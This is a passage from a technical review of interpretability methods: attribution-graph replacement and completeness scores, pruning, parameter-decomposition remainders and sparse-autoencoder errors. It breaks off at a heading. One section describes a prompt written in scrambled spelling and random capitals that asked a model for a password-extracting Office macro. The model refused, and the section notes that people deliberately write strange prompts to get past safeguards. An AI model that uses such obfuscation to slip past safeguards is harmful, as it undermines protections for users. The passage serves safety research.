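Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and then rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The result is a matrix A, in which the entry for target v and source u is the share of v's input that comes directly from u. Influence can also travel through intermediate nodes. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the matrix

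B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out both scores in full for a single output logit t. Every path that leads to t begins at either a token embedding or an error node, so the influence of these two kinds of node on t adds up to 1. The replacement score is the embeddings' share:

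Replacement = Σ_(embeddings e) B_te

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature, and for the logit itself, let f_v be the share of its direct input that does not come from error nodes. Completeness is the average of f_v, weighted by each node's influence on the logit:

Completeness = Σ_v B_tv f_v / Σ_v B_tv

where the logit counts with a weight of 1.

Suppose the logit takes 0.6 of its input from a feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature takes 0.7 of its input from a token embedding and 0.3 from another error node. The only path from the embedding to the logit has a strength of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is the replacement score. The two error nodes supply the other 0.58, of which 0.4 arrives directly and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 passes through the feature. For completeness, the logit has f = 0.6 and a weight of 1, and the feature has f = 0.7 and a weight of 0.6:

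Completeness = (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.6) = 1.02 / 1.6 ≈ 0.64

The replacement score is lower than completeness because it excludes any path that starts at an error node, even if the path later goes through a feature. The gap widens as paths get longer. In a chain where every node takes 0.8 of its input from the node before it and 0.2 from an error node, completeness is 0.8 at any length, while the replacement score is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four.

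Because the replacement score uses absolute values, an error node that lowers a logit counts as much as one that raises it, and two errors that cancel each other still count in full. So a score of 0.6 doesn't mean the features alone would produce 60% of the logit.

### Published scores

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for the 18-layer model's completion of "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With a CLT of 10 million features, replacement was 0.61 and completeness was 0.80. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. The two graphs are almost equally complete at each step, but far more of the influence in the CLT graph traces all the way back to the prompt. The CLT's shorter paths probably explain much of this difference. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with the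 per-layer transcoders.

These figures describe one prompt. Over a set of 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) improved the average scores more than any other change in method, and that adding features helped a lot but with diminishing returns. Two groups published figures for open CLTs in 2026. *CLT-Forge*, by Draye, Palit and colleagues, reports approximate scores for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with about 1.2 million features on a larger open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts.

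| Source | Model and dictionary | Replacement | Completeness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 | One prompt |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 | One prompt |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs | About 0.8 | About 0.95 | Approximate overall figures |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, their new CLT | 0.617 | 0.902 | Mean of 100 prompts |
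| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with JumpReLU | 0.589 | 0.897 | Mean of 100 prompts |

On the Qwen model, nearly two fifths of the influence on an average output starts at error nodes, even though features and embeddings supply about 90% of the input to the important nodes. In the simple chain above, both figures would hold if paths were between four and five steps long.

Comparing scores between papers is risky because the models and prompts differ. Zhuo and colleagues, like Ameisen and colleagues, left out prompts whose next token was easy to predict. Text length also matters. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rose with the number of turns in a conversation, but its explanations are untested guesses.

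The scores also don't always track reconstruction quality. When Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of CLT, the one with JumpReLU left the most variance unexplained, 32% against 27% for their own. But it had the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its having more active features, 452 per token against 360. With more active features, influence can flow along more paths that avoid the error nodes.

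Matching the original model's predictions more closely doesn't guarantee a higher replacement score either. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried to train for the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

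A perfect score is easy to get without explaining anything. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the original MLPs, with all their neurons, have a replacement score of 1.0 because nothing is left over for an error node. A high score is therefore informative only if the number of active parts is small and people can understand them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a person's label for a feature is often much too coarse to predict exactly when the feature will activate, a source of error that neither score includes.

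### What pruning removes

A full attribution graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

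When scoring, Lindsey and colleagues count a pruned node as error by adding its contribution to the error node at the same layer and token. In the worked example, suppose that the logit's 0.6 comes from two features, 0.5 from one and 0.1 from the other, and that each takes 0.7 of its input from the embedding. This split leaves the scores unchanged. Pruning the weaker feature moves its 0.1 to the error, which lowers replacement from 0.42 to 0.35 and completeness from 0.64 to 0.57.

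Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on another acronym prompt:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the input to the remaining nodes, weighted by their influence, comes from errors or pruned features. Pruned features are less of a problem because a researcher can restore and inspect them. Lindsey and colleagues recommend relying on pruning. For a given final size, they got better scores by training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as they wanted in the end, then pruning.

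The diagrams in published case studies are smaller than the pruned graphs they come from. Researchers pick out the interesting part of a pruned graph and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The published scores therefore overstate how much of the computation such a diagram covers. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, has versions of both scores for these smaller diagrams. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only features that belong to a group count towards these versions.

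### Findings despite the errors, and a refusal they hid

The main argument for tolerating the errors is that the graphs have led to discoveries about large models. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of paths estimates the answer and another computes its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the two combine to give 95. Another graph led to a circuit in which features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, which suggests one way a model might make up facts about a name it only partly recognises.

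Other groups have repeated some of this work on open models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". Hanna and colleagues found the same intermediate step in Gemma-2 2B, and swapping the Texas features for California ones made "Sacramento" the most likely answer. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo made 45,596 such swaps on the same model with a public CLT. They report that their labelled groups of features steered the output as predicted in all four subject areas they tested.

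In these cases, enough of the important path went through features for people to follow it. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a case where it didn't. They asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling with random capital letters, for an Office macro that would search for and extract passwords. Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active where its reply began, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed that something in those words had led to the refusal, but people couldn't use it to find out what.

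Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the prompt is very unlike the text the CLT was trained on. The error nodes at least made the failure obvious, whereas a graph without them would have shown refusal features with most of their input missing. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose, so the method may be weakest on some of the inputs that safety researchers most want to understand. The problem also arises with other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that in many of their graphs, error nodes were "simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits.

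## The case that exact summation only moves the remainder

A parameter decomposition has no error nodes, because its components, including Δ, add up to the weights. But an explanation of one output names only the active subcomponents, and the rest of the weights also act on the input. A sceptic can object that the unexplained part of the computation has only moved from the error nodes to the rest of the weights. Nobody seems to have argued this at length in print, so the algebra and the two-dimensional examples are derivations from the method's definitions, not published results. The measurements on language models come from the papers named with them.

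### One leftover with two names

Let A again be the set of subcomponents that a decomposition marks as active on an input x. Subtracting their output from Wx gives

Wx − Σ_(c in A) u_c(v_c·x) = Σ_(c not in A) u_c(v_c·x) + Δx

The left side is the remainder, the part of the matrix's output that the active subcomponents don't account for. The two sides are always equal because the weights sum exactly, but exact summation doesn't limit how large they are.

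The matrix W = diag(3, 1) triples the first entry of a vector and leaves the second unchanged. It is the exact sum of two rank-one parts, diag(3, 0) and diag(0, 1), so Δ = 0. For x = (1, 0.6), the output is (3, 0.6). If only the first part counts as active, the explanation covers (3, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0.6). The remainder has squared length 0.36 and the output has squared length 9.36, so 3.8% of the output's squared length is unexplained even though the parts sum exactly to W.

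Suppose a transcoder predicts (3, 0) for the same input. Its dictionary error is also (0, 0.6), which an attribution graph would display as an error node. The parameter decomposition assigns the same vector to an inactive subcomponent. Someone who reads only the active parts knows equally little about the vector in both cases.

The share left over depends on the input. For x = (1, 3), the output is (3, 3), and an explanation that uses only the first part leaves out half of it. A good decomposition would mark the second part as active on that input, but only because of the learned importances, since the parts have the same sum whichever ones are marked active.

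A small missing share can also matter a lot. If the next layer uses only the second entry, it depends entirely on the missing 3.8%. VPD has some protection against this because it measures importance by the effect on the model's final predictions, whereas a transcoder that only minimises the squared error at its own layer has no such protection.

### A worthless split that leaves nothing over

Judging a decomposition by the size of its remainder, rather than by its exact sum, also fails. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table with one invented component for each training text and a last component that corrects the total. They count this last component as an ordinary one with an importance of zero, so the remainder Δ is zero and the penalty on its size detects nothing.

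Two inputs are enough to build such a table for W = diag(3, 1). Let x₁ = (1, 0.6) and x₂ = (0.6, 1), with outputs y₁ = (3, 0.6) and y₂ = (1.8, 1). Both inputs have a squared length of 1.36. Define

P₁ = y₁x₁ᵀ / 1.36

P₂ = y₂x₂ᵀ / 1.36

R = W − P₁ − P₂

The three parts sum to W by construction. P₁ turns x₁ into exactly y₁, and P₂ turns x₂ into exactly y₂. If P₁ is the only active part on x₁, the remainder is zero, lower than the 3.8% left by the sensible split. But P₁ is built from only one input and its correct output, so it contains no information about how W treats other inputs, and a third input would need a third component.

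The remainder on x₁ is zero because two large contributions cancel. P₂ adds (1.59, 0.88) to the output and R subtracts the same amount. Switching R off while keeping P₂ on changes the output by 35% of its squared length, even though both parts are supposedly unimportant on x₁. In the sensible split, no mask on the inactive part can change the output by more than 3.8%. Ablating the inactive parts in different combinations therefore exposes the lookup table, which neither the exact sum nor the size of the remainder reveals.

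Both the post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* and Bushnaq and colleagues treat summing to the original weights as one training aim among several, and a decomposition can meet that aim perfectly while failing at all the others. So the sceptic is right that an exact sum by itself guarantees nothing about mechanisms. Finding out whether the remainder is harmless in a real model requires measurements.

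### What the inactive subcomponents are worth

The four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 9,972 "alive" subcomponents, meaning those whose average importance is above one in a million. On an average token, 205 of these are active, or eight or nine per weight matrix, and the other 98% belong to the remainder.

Leaving out Δ adds only 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) to the model's loss of 2.71, while leaving out the inactive subcomponents as well adds another 0.22. Nearly all the added loss therefore comes from the inactive subcomponents, which the exact sum includes and the explanation omits. Removing the inactive subcomponents first might change this split, because Δ could matter more once they are gone.

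The full model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 6.7%. With only the active subcomponents, this falls to about 5.3%, which is noticeably worse but still far better than guessing among 50,277 possible tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues also convert each loss into "pretraining compute recovered". They look up the point on the original model's training curve where it had the same loss, and report how much of the total training compute it had used by then. This makes the gap look much larger:

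| What stays on (Δ left out) | Cross-entropy | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The model trained for 100,000 steps, so 11.8% means the active subcomponents alone predict text about as well as the model did after 11,800 steps.

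This measure exaggerates small differences near the end of training, when the loss falls very slowly. The first 0.01 nats of added loss correspond to 17.6% of the compute. The curve is probably especially flat for this model, which saw about 52 billion tokens, a lot for its size. Even at equal loss, a model with some parts removed may fail on quite different texts from one that stopped training early.

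Few other papers report this measure, and Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparison, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). There, an SAE with 16 million features recovered 10% of the pretraining compute when it replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers between 8% and 27% while replacing all 24 matrices, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider favourable. They add that the comparison assumes the two models were similarly close to optimal in their use of training compute, which may not be true. The models also differ so much in size that the comparison is weak evidence for either method.

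Average loss can also understate changes in individual predictions, because a change that raises the loss on one token may lower it on another. Random masks raised the cross-entropy by 0.13 nats. Even in a gentler test that masked only a random selection of the matrices at a time, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.24. The masked model's predictions therefore moved further from the original's than the rise in loss suggests.

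### Masks chosen to do harm

Random masks show what the remainder does on average. To find out what it can do at worst, Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimizer search for the most damaging masks on 128 texts of 512 tokens each:

| Optimizer steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a KL divergence of 0.83, the masked model gives the tokens that the original predicts about 44% of their original probability, again as a geometric mean. At 40.2, the two models' predictions have practically nothing in common. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.2, so the optimizer reaches more than half that figure by ablating only parts that the decomposition allows it to ablate.

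This is the sceptic's best evidence. If the inactive parts did nothing, no combination of them could ruin the output. The optimizer can use both Δ and the inactive subcomponents, so we can't tell from the figures which does more damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict a demand, because in theoretical models of superposition an optimizer can add up the harmless interference from circuits that an input doesn't use.

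A rough calculation supports them. On an average token, about 9,767 live subcomponents are inactive. If each one shifts a given logit by 0.001, up or down at random, turning them all on typically shifts it by about 0.1, which hardly matters. An optimizer that turns on only the half that push the logit up shifts it by 4.9, which multiplies the token's odds by more than 130. For n subcomponents of equal effect, the optimizer's shift is larger than the typical one by a factor of about half the square root of n. Larger models with more subcomponents should therefore be harder to make fully robust, even if their decompositions are just as good.

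But the argument applies best to masks tailored to a single text, and the published test mostly prevents such tailoring by making the optimizer use the same choices for all 128 texts. Interference that adds up on one text should mostly cancel on the others, so such accidents alone seem unlikely to produce a divergence of 40 across the whole batch. Still, the optimizer has about 39,000 numbers to adjust and only 128 texts, so after 320 steps it may be fitting noise in that batch. Applying its masks to new texts would help separate the two explanations, because only a systematic fault would carry over.

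Bushnaq and colleagues don't attribute the whole result to harmless interference. They list the lack of robustness as a limitation of their work and suspect that much higher levels are achievable. They also concede that the inactive circuits in their theoretical example "really are *somewhat* involved" in computing the output. They think a description that omits these circuits is mostly but not completely faithful, and worth having because it is much shorter. The sceptic could accept all of this, since Bushnaq and colleagues are agreeing that there is a remainder and arguing that it seldom matters.

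### Parts trained to be removable

Defenders can also point out that VPD trains the inactive parts to be removable. Training a dictionary makes its error small but does not constrain how removing that error affects the model's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition with one trained in the same way but without the adversarial loss. The version trained with that loss had a much lower cross-entropy, especially when the inactive parts were almost completely off. But 0.22 nats remained, so the training only partly achieved its aim.

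VPD's losses depend only on the final predictions, so the inactive parts may still change the hidden activations, as long as later layers correct the change or are unaffected by it. The mean squared difference from the original hidden activations was 0.41 under random masks, and 0.85 when each subcomponent was scaled by its importance. It is hard to tell how serious these differences are without knowing the typical size of the activations, but removing more of the remainder clearly moves the activations further from their original values.

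Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard this as a fault. They argue that a decomposition that perfectly reproduced the hidden activations would also reproduce interference that doesn't affect performance. When they added a loss term for the hidden activations, the error under random masks fell only from 0.41 to 0.33. Their position is reasonable if the goal is to explain predictions, but anyone who wants to know what an intermediate layer represents still has a remainder that the exact sum doesn't reduce.

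A removable component may also still be used. For example, a backup circuit is removable while the main circuit is intact, so a decomposition may correctly classify it as unimportant and put it in the remainder.

### A score that training could have improved

The method could also have reached a loss below 2.94, but Bushnaq and colleagues leave this score out of the training loss because training improves it too easily.

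The training masks include the case where every inactive part is off, but it is only one extreme of an enormous range. Random sampling almost never produces it, because thousands of independent random numbers would all have to be close to zero at once. An optimizer would select it only if it did more damage than the alternatives. The figure of 2.94 therefore comes from a condition that the decomposition was hardly trained on.

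Bushnaq and colleagues ran a search that does aim for this score, using the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for new importances that would preserve only this prediction. When they scored the search with the importances themselves as masks, it found six subcomponents that give "her" a probability of 0.895, so by this measure the rest of the network only makes the prediction worse.

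But when an optimizer chose masks for the parts left out, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search with random and adversarial masks, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst masks lowered the probability only to 0.443. The six subcomponents form two paths, one that carries the femaleness of "princess" forward and one that identifies "lost" as a verb likely to precede a pronoun. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, these paths are enough to favour "her", but don't suppress paths that would predict something else. A similar sentence about a prince gave the same pattern, with six subcomponents in the first search and 160 in the second.

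Their forum post, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adds that the result casts doubt on most other methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, because those methods either use random ablations or don't use adversarial ones.

The defence is right that the loss of 2.94 describes this particular decomposition, not the limits of parameter decomposition. But if training can make the remainder look negligible without capturing more of the model, a small remainder would have been poor evidence too. The defence also doesn't help a reader who has the 205 active subcomponents and wants to know what the others contribute.

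### Inactive here, important elsewhere

The remainder of a parameter decomposition is a list of terms, u_c(v_c·x), each from a specific subcomponent, whereas a dictionary error is a single vector with no parts. A researcher can compute every term, rank the terms by size, and study each subcomponent on the texts where it is important. In the example with W = diag(3, 1), the leftover (0, 0.6) comes from a subcomponent that copies the second entry of the input, as an input such as (0, 1) shows.

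This also lets a researcher who finds the remainder too large add inactive subcomponents to the explanation until only Δx is left. In the language model, switching them all back on lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72. A dictionary doesn't allow this, because its inactive features have an activation of zero on that input, so adding them to the explanation leaves the error unchanged.

The objection that exact summation *only* moves the remainder is overstated. Moving it is an improvement because the remainder then consists of parts that are the same on every input. However, the advantage depends on how well people understand those parts, since the original neurons also divide a layer's output into an exact list of terms.

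Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD's subcomponents in the small language model with an intruder test, in which a language model sees several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. The subcomponents did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 didn't count as active. But some individual subcomponents received automatic labels such as "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern".

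An outside test on larger models was much less favourable. *Weights Read and Write Features* applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models and ran an intruder test in which guessing scores 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring importances below 0.1 didn't raise the scores on the larger models clearly above chance. The paper also found that deleting the subcomponents that appeared to affect a chosen SAE feature most changed that feature no more selectively than deleting the same number at random.

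These results may underrate VPD. The tests used the same coefficient for the importance penalty on all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues call it one of the most sensitive settings and say it often needs tuning. The paper reporting the tests also promotes a rival method, but it says that adjusting the penalty automatically during training did not change its conclusions. So far, there is evidence from one small model that people can learn something useful by looking up the parts of the remainder, but little evidence that they can do so in larger models.

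In the small model, 28,940 subcomponents are "dead". Their average importance is practically zero, so there are no other inputs on which to study them, but they still count towards the sum. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) uses a variant of the method that deliberately leaves much of the network in Δ. To stop dead subcomponents from interfering with the reconstruction, it adds a loss term with every subcomponent fully on and Δ off, and a penalty that shrinks dead subcomponents towards zero. VPD has no such shrinking penalty, so its dead subcomponents may also hold some of the weights. If they do, that part of the remainder is no easier to interpret than Δ.

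Even a good label covers only part of what a subcomponent does. People derive the label from texts where the subcomponent is important, while the remainder consists of its effects on all other texts. Suppose a subcomponent helps predict the names of months and also contributes slightly to the output on a text about brackets. The month label doesn't explain the second contribution, which may be interference or a minor role that nobody has noticed. Telling the two apart takes a separate investigation.

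Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly binary importances with a sliding scale. A single decomposition could then give descriptions of different lengths, from a short one with only the most important subcomponents to one that recovers the model's full performance. People could choose how much to leave out for a given purpose. The adversarial tests suggest that the order in which subcomponents are added would matter, because adding a badly chosen set can make the predictions far worse than adding none. The fullest description would contain thousands of subcomponents for a model with only four layers.

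## What the error of sparse dictionaries contains

We can't tell from a sparse dictionary what its error contains. The error could be harmless noise, features that a larger dictionary would find, or structure that no dictionary of this kind can express, however large.

### Errors compared with random noise

If the error were noise, random noise of the same size should affect the model just as much. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing an activation x with either its SAE reconstruction x̂ or a random vector at the same distance from x, then measuring the KL divergence from the original predictions. Over 2 million tokens, reconstructions of the residual stream changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only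 0.9 to 1.7.

SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but this doesn't explain the gap, because shortening the original activation by the same amount hardly affected the predictions. Errors building up across tokens don't explain it either, since replacing the activation at a single token still gave a ratio above two. The gap also varied widely between reconstructions. Many did about as much harm as random vectors, while many others did far more.

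The comparison with random errors turned out to be the weak point. Gurnee had suggested that a model might use only some of the available directions. Suppose activations vary in 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores the rest. A random error then has half its squared length in directions the model ignores. For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared length, so this alone would give a ratio of about two.

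One reader of the post saw the result as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. A random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to every feature, so it changes each one only slightly, and the model can probably filter that out. An SAE that had learned the right directions would instead make errors along real feature directions, which would do more harm. Gurnee thought the large variation between reconstructions suggested a more complicated explanation.

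According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, used a more realistic comparison. They moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the effect disappeared. Dictionary errors therefore seem no more harmful than other realistic changes of the same size, but they do more harm than random noise, so they can't be dismissed as noise.

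### A floor in the scaling laws

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how the error shrinks as dictionaries grow. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 with n features, k of them active at a time, they fitted this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the mean squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term falls as n grows. The second doesn't contain n, so adding features can't reduce it.

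With 128 active features, the second term is fitted as a constant 0.177. Going from 131,000 features to 16.8 million lowers the first term by two thirds, from 0.159 to 0.054, but lowers the total error by less than a third, from 0.336 to 0.231. The constant term then makes up about three quarters of the remaining error. Allowing more active features lowers this constant only slowly, from 0.199 with 32 active features to 0.177 with 128.

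Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant term, but including one made their fits much better. They suggested that activations may contain other components, such as unstructured noise, that a sparse dictionary can hardly model.

However, nobody has measured this floor directly. A 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, points out that it is an extrapolation from a fitted curve. The floor also can't hold at every dictionary size, because an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature. Gao and colleagues mention this case and call such a dictionary completely structureless. The floor is better evidence about dictionaries of practical size than about what is possible in principle.

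### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to explain the constant. They examined 329 published SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit linear regressions and the rest to test them.

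One regression predicts the squared length of the error, and the other predicts the whole error vector:

‖e(x)‖² ≈ a·x

e(x) ≈ Bx

Least squares determines the vector a and the matrix B, and both regressions include a constant. The first usually predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. The second predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and it did worse for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features.

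A small example shows why the error's predictability matters. Suppose an activation x = (x₁, x₂) is the sum of two perpendicular features, and the dictionary has learned only the first. The error is (0, x₂), which is a linear function of x, so the matrix B can predict it exactly. If the dictionary instead learns both features but sets any feature activation below 1 to zero, each entry of the error equals the feature's activation when that is below 1 and zero otherwise, which no matrix can reproduce. Missing features can therefore produce a linear error, while mistakes in encoding learned features tend to produce a nonlinear one.

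The length of the error is informative for a similar reason. Suppose two perpendicular features have fixed strengths of 3 and 4 when they are on. If at least one is on, the squared length of their sum x is 9, 16 or 25. The dot product of x with a = (3, 4) gives exactly these values, so a linear function of x predicts its squared length. When a linear function predicts a vector's squared length well, the vector may therefore be a sum of nearly perpendicular features. A linear function predicts the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly.

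Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and whatever remains the nonlinear error. The nonlinear share of the activation's variance is

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where R² is the share of the variance in x that the reconstruction and the linear error explain together. One might suspect that B merely corrects for reconstructions that are too short. They were about 10% too short in the Gemma dictionaries, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so B was doing more than rescaling.

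In the middle layers, as dictionaries grew and the number of active features stayed fixed, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear share stayed roughly constant. The same happened on individual tokens. In the other layers tested, the nonlinear share also fell somewhat, although there were too few dictionary sizes to be sure. The tokens with large errors were mostly the same in small and large dictionaries.

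If these trends continue, even a very large dictionary would not reduce the nonlinear error. Some linear error would also remain, because the fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear error.

### The assumptions behind the split

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features yᵢ with strengths wᵢ, plus a dense component D(x) that a few directions can't represent. D(x) might be noise or something nonlinear. If the dictionary learns the m most common features, with some inaccuracy, the error has three parts:

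e(x) = D(x) + I(x) + Σ_(i > m) wᵢyᵢ

I(x) = Σ_(i ≤ m) (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ)

The last sum in the first line contains the features the dictionary lacks. I(x), the "introduced error", is the difference between the learned features and the true ones. The hypothesis is that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

This reading needs two further assumptions. One is that no linear function of x can predict any part of I(x). If one can, the method overestimates the dense component. The other is that the learned features are perpendicular to everything else. If they aren't, some of the dense component and of the missing features will end up in the nonlinear error.

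Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations with known contents. They took SAE reconstructions as the true activations, deleted some features from the dictionary, and added noise to imitate the dense component or the introduced error. Their estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the matching noise, and at most 0.14 with the other kind. When they built the activations from random vectors instead, the method failed even without noise. The split may therefore be reliable only if a model's real features resemble those that SAEs learn.

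Three more experiments compared the linear and nonlinear errors. The squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error, and an automated test rated the features from the nonlinear error about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and an SAE could still explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, which supposedly contains few features.

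The last experiment added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction inside Gemma 2 9B. Each part recovered the lost cross-entropy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more. So leaving out the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse, even if that error is only a by-product of the dictionary.

### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

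An SAE chooses its active features in a single step, and a slower search can often choose better ones. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but chose the activations with a search called gradient pursuit, allowing no more active features than before. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear share hardly changed. This suggests that badly chosen activations are not the main source of the nonlinear error. The learned directions or the limit on active features may contribute more.

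The SAE outputs of earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the variance in the total error. The reconstruction at the same layer predicted half of the nonlinear error, but that figure is partly an artefact, because the definition of the nonlinear error contains the reconstruction.

Missing features should be easier to recover with a dictionary that covers a narrower subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for the two Gemma models on about 50 million tokens of medical text. These explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. Their error was also less linearly predictable, which would make sense if the linearly predictable part of the general-purpose SAEs' error had contained medical features that those SAEs lacked. However,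 each narrow dictionary is trained to do well only on its own subject, so a researcher would need many of them to cover a whole model.

### What the errors do in one circuit

These results don't show what role the errors play in a particular behaviour. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in Gemma 2 2B with the subject-verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used.

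They scored a circuit C by comparing its logit difference m(C) with that of the full model M and of an empty circuit, in which every part has its average value:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The score becomes extreme when the full model is unsure, because the denominator is then close to zero. The evaluation therefore includes only the sentences on which the model was confident, 16,433 out of 50,538. For a circuit with about 1,000 nodes, this lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.53, because a few extreme values had inflated the average.

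Next the researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two. The score fell to 0.13. They then restored about 25 SAE features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, but left the errors averaged, and the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the errors' influence on the answer therefore seems to pass through features that the SAEs capture in later layers. Computing these features apparently requires something in the earlier errors.

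Kutsyk and colleagues had expected a single feature for plural subjects to account for the effect, but it didn't. They still favour the idea that the errors contain intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers. The steps might not correspond to any feature until they are complete, so a dictionary for one layer would miss them. But the same results could come from ordinary features the SAEs failed to learn, or from an older, redundant mechanism the model still uses. The researchers tried to test their idea by training a dictionary on several layers at once, but too many of its features never became active.

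A reader suggested that the errors might just keep activations within the range that later layers can handle, in which case only their nonlinear part should matter. Kutsyk and colleagues replied that inserting errors from a sentence that needs the other verb form pushes the model towards that form, so the errors seem to contain information about the sentence. They hadn't tested the linear and nonlinear parts separately.

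They also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read facts from the errors. At first these probes did better than probes trained on the full activations, which suggested that the errors held information in an unusually clear form. The advantage disappeared when they fitted the probes with a better method.

### Dense and curved features

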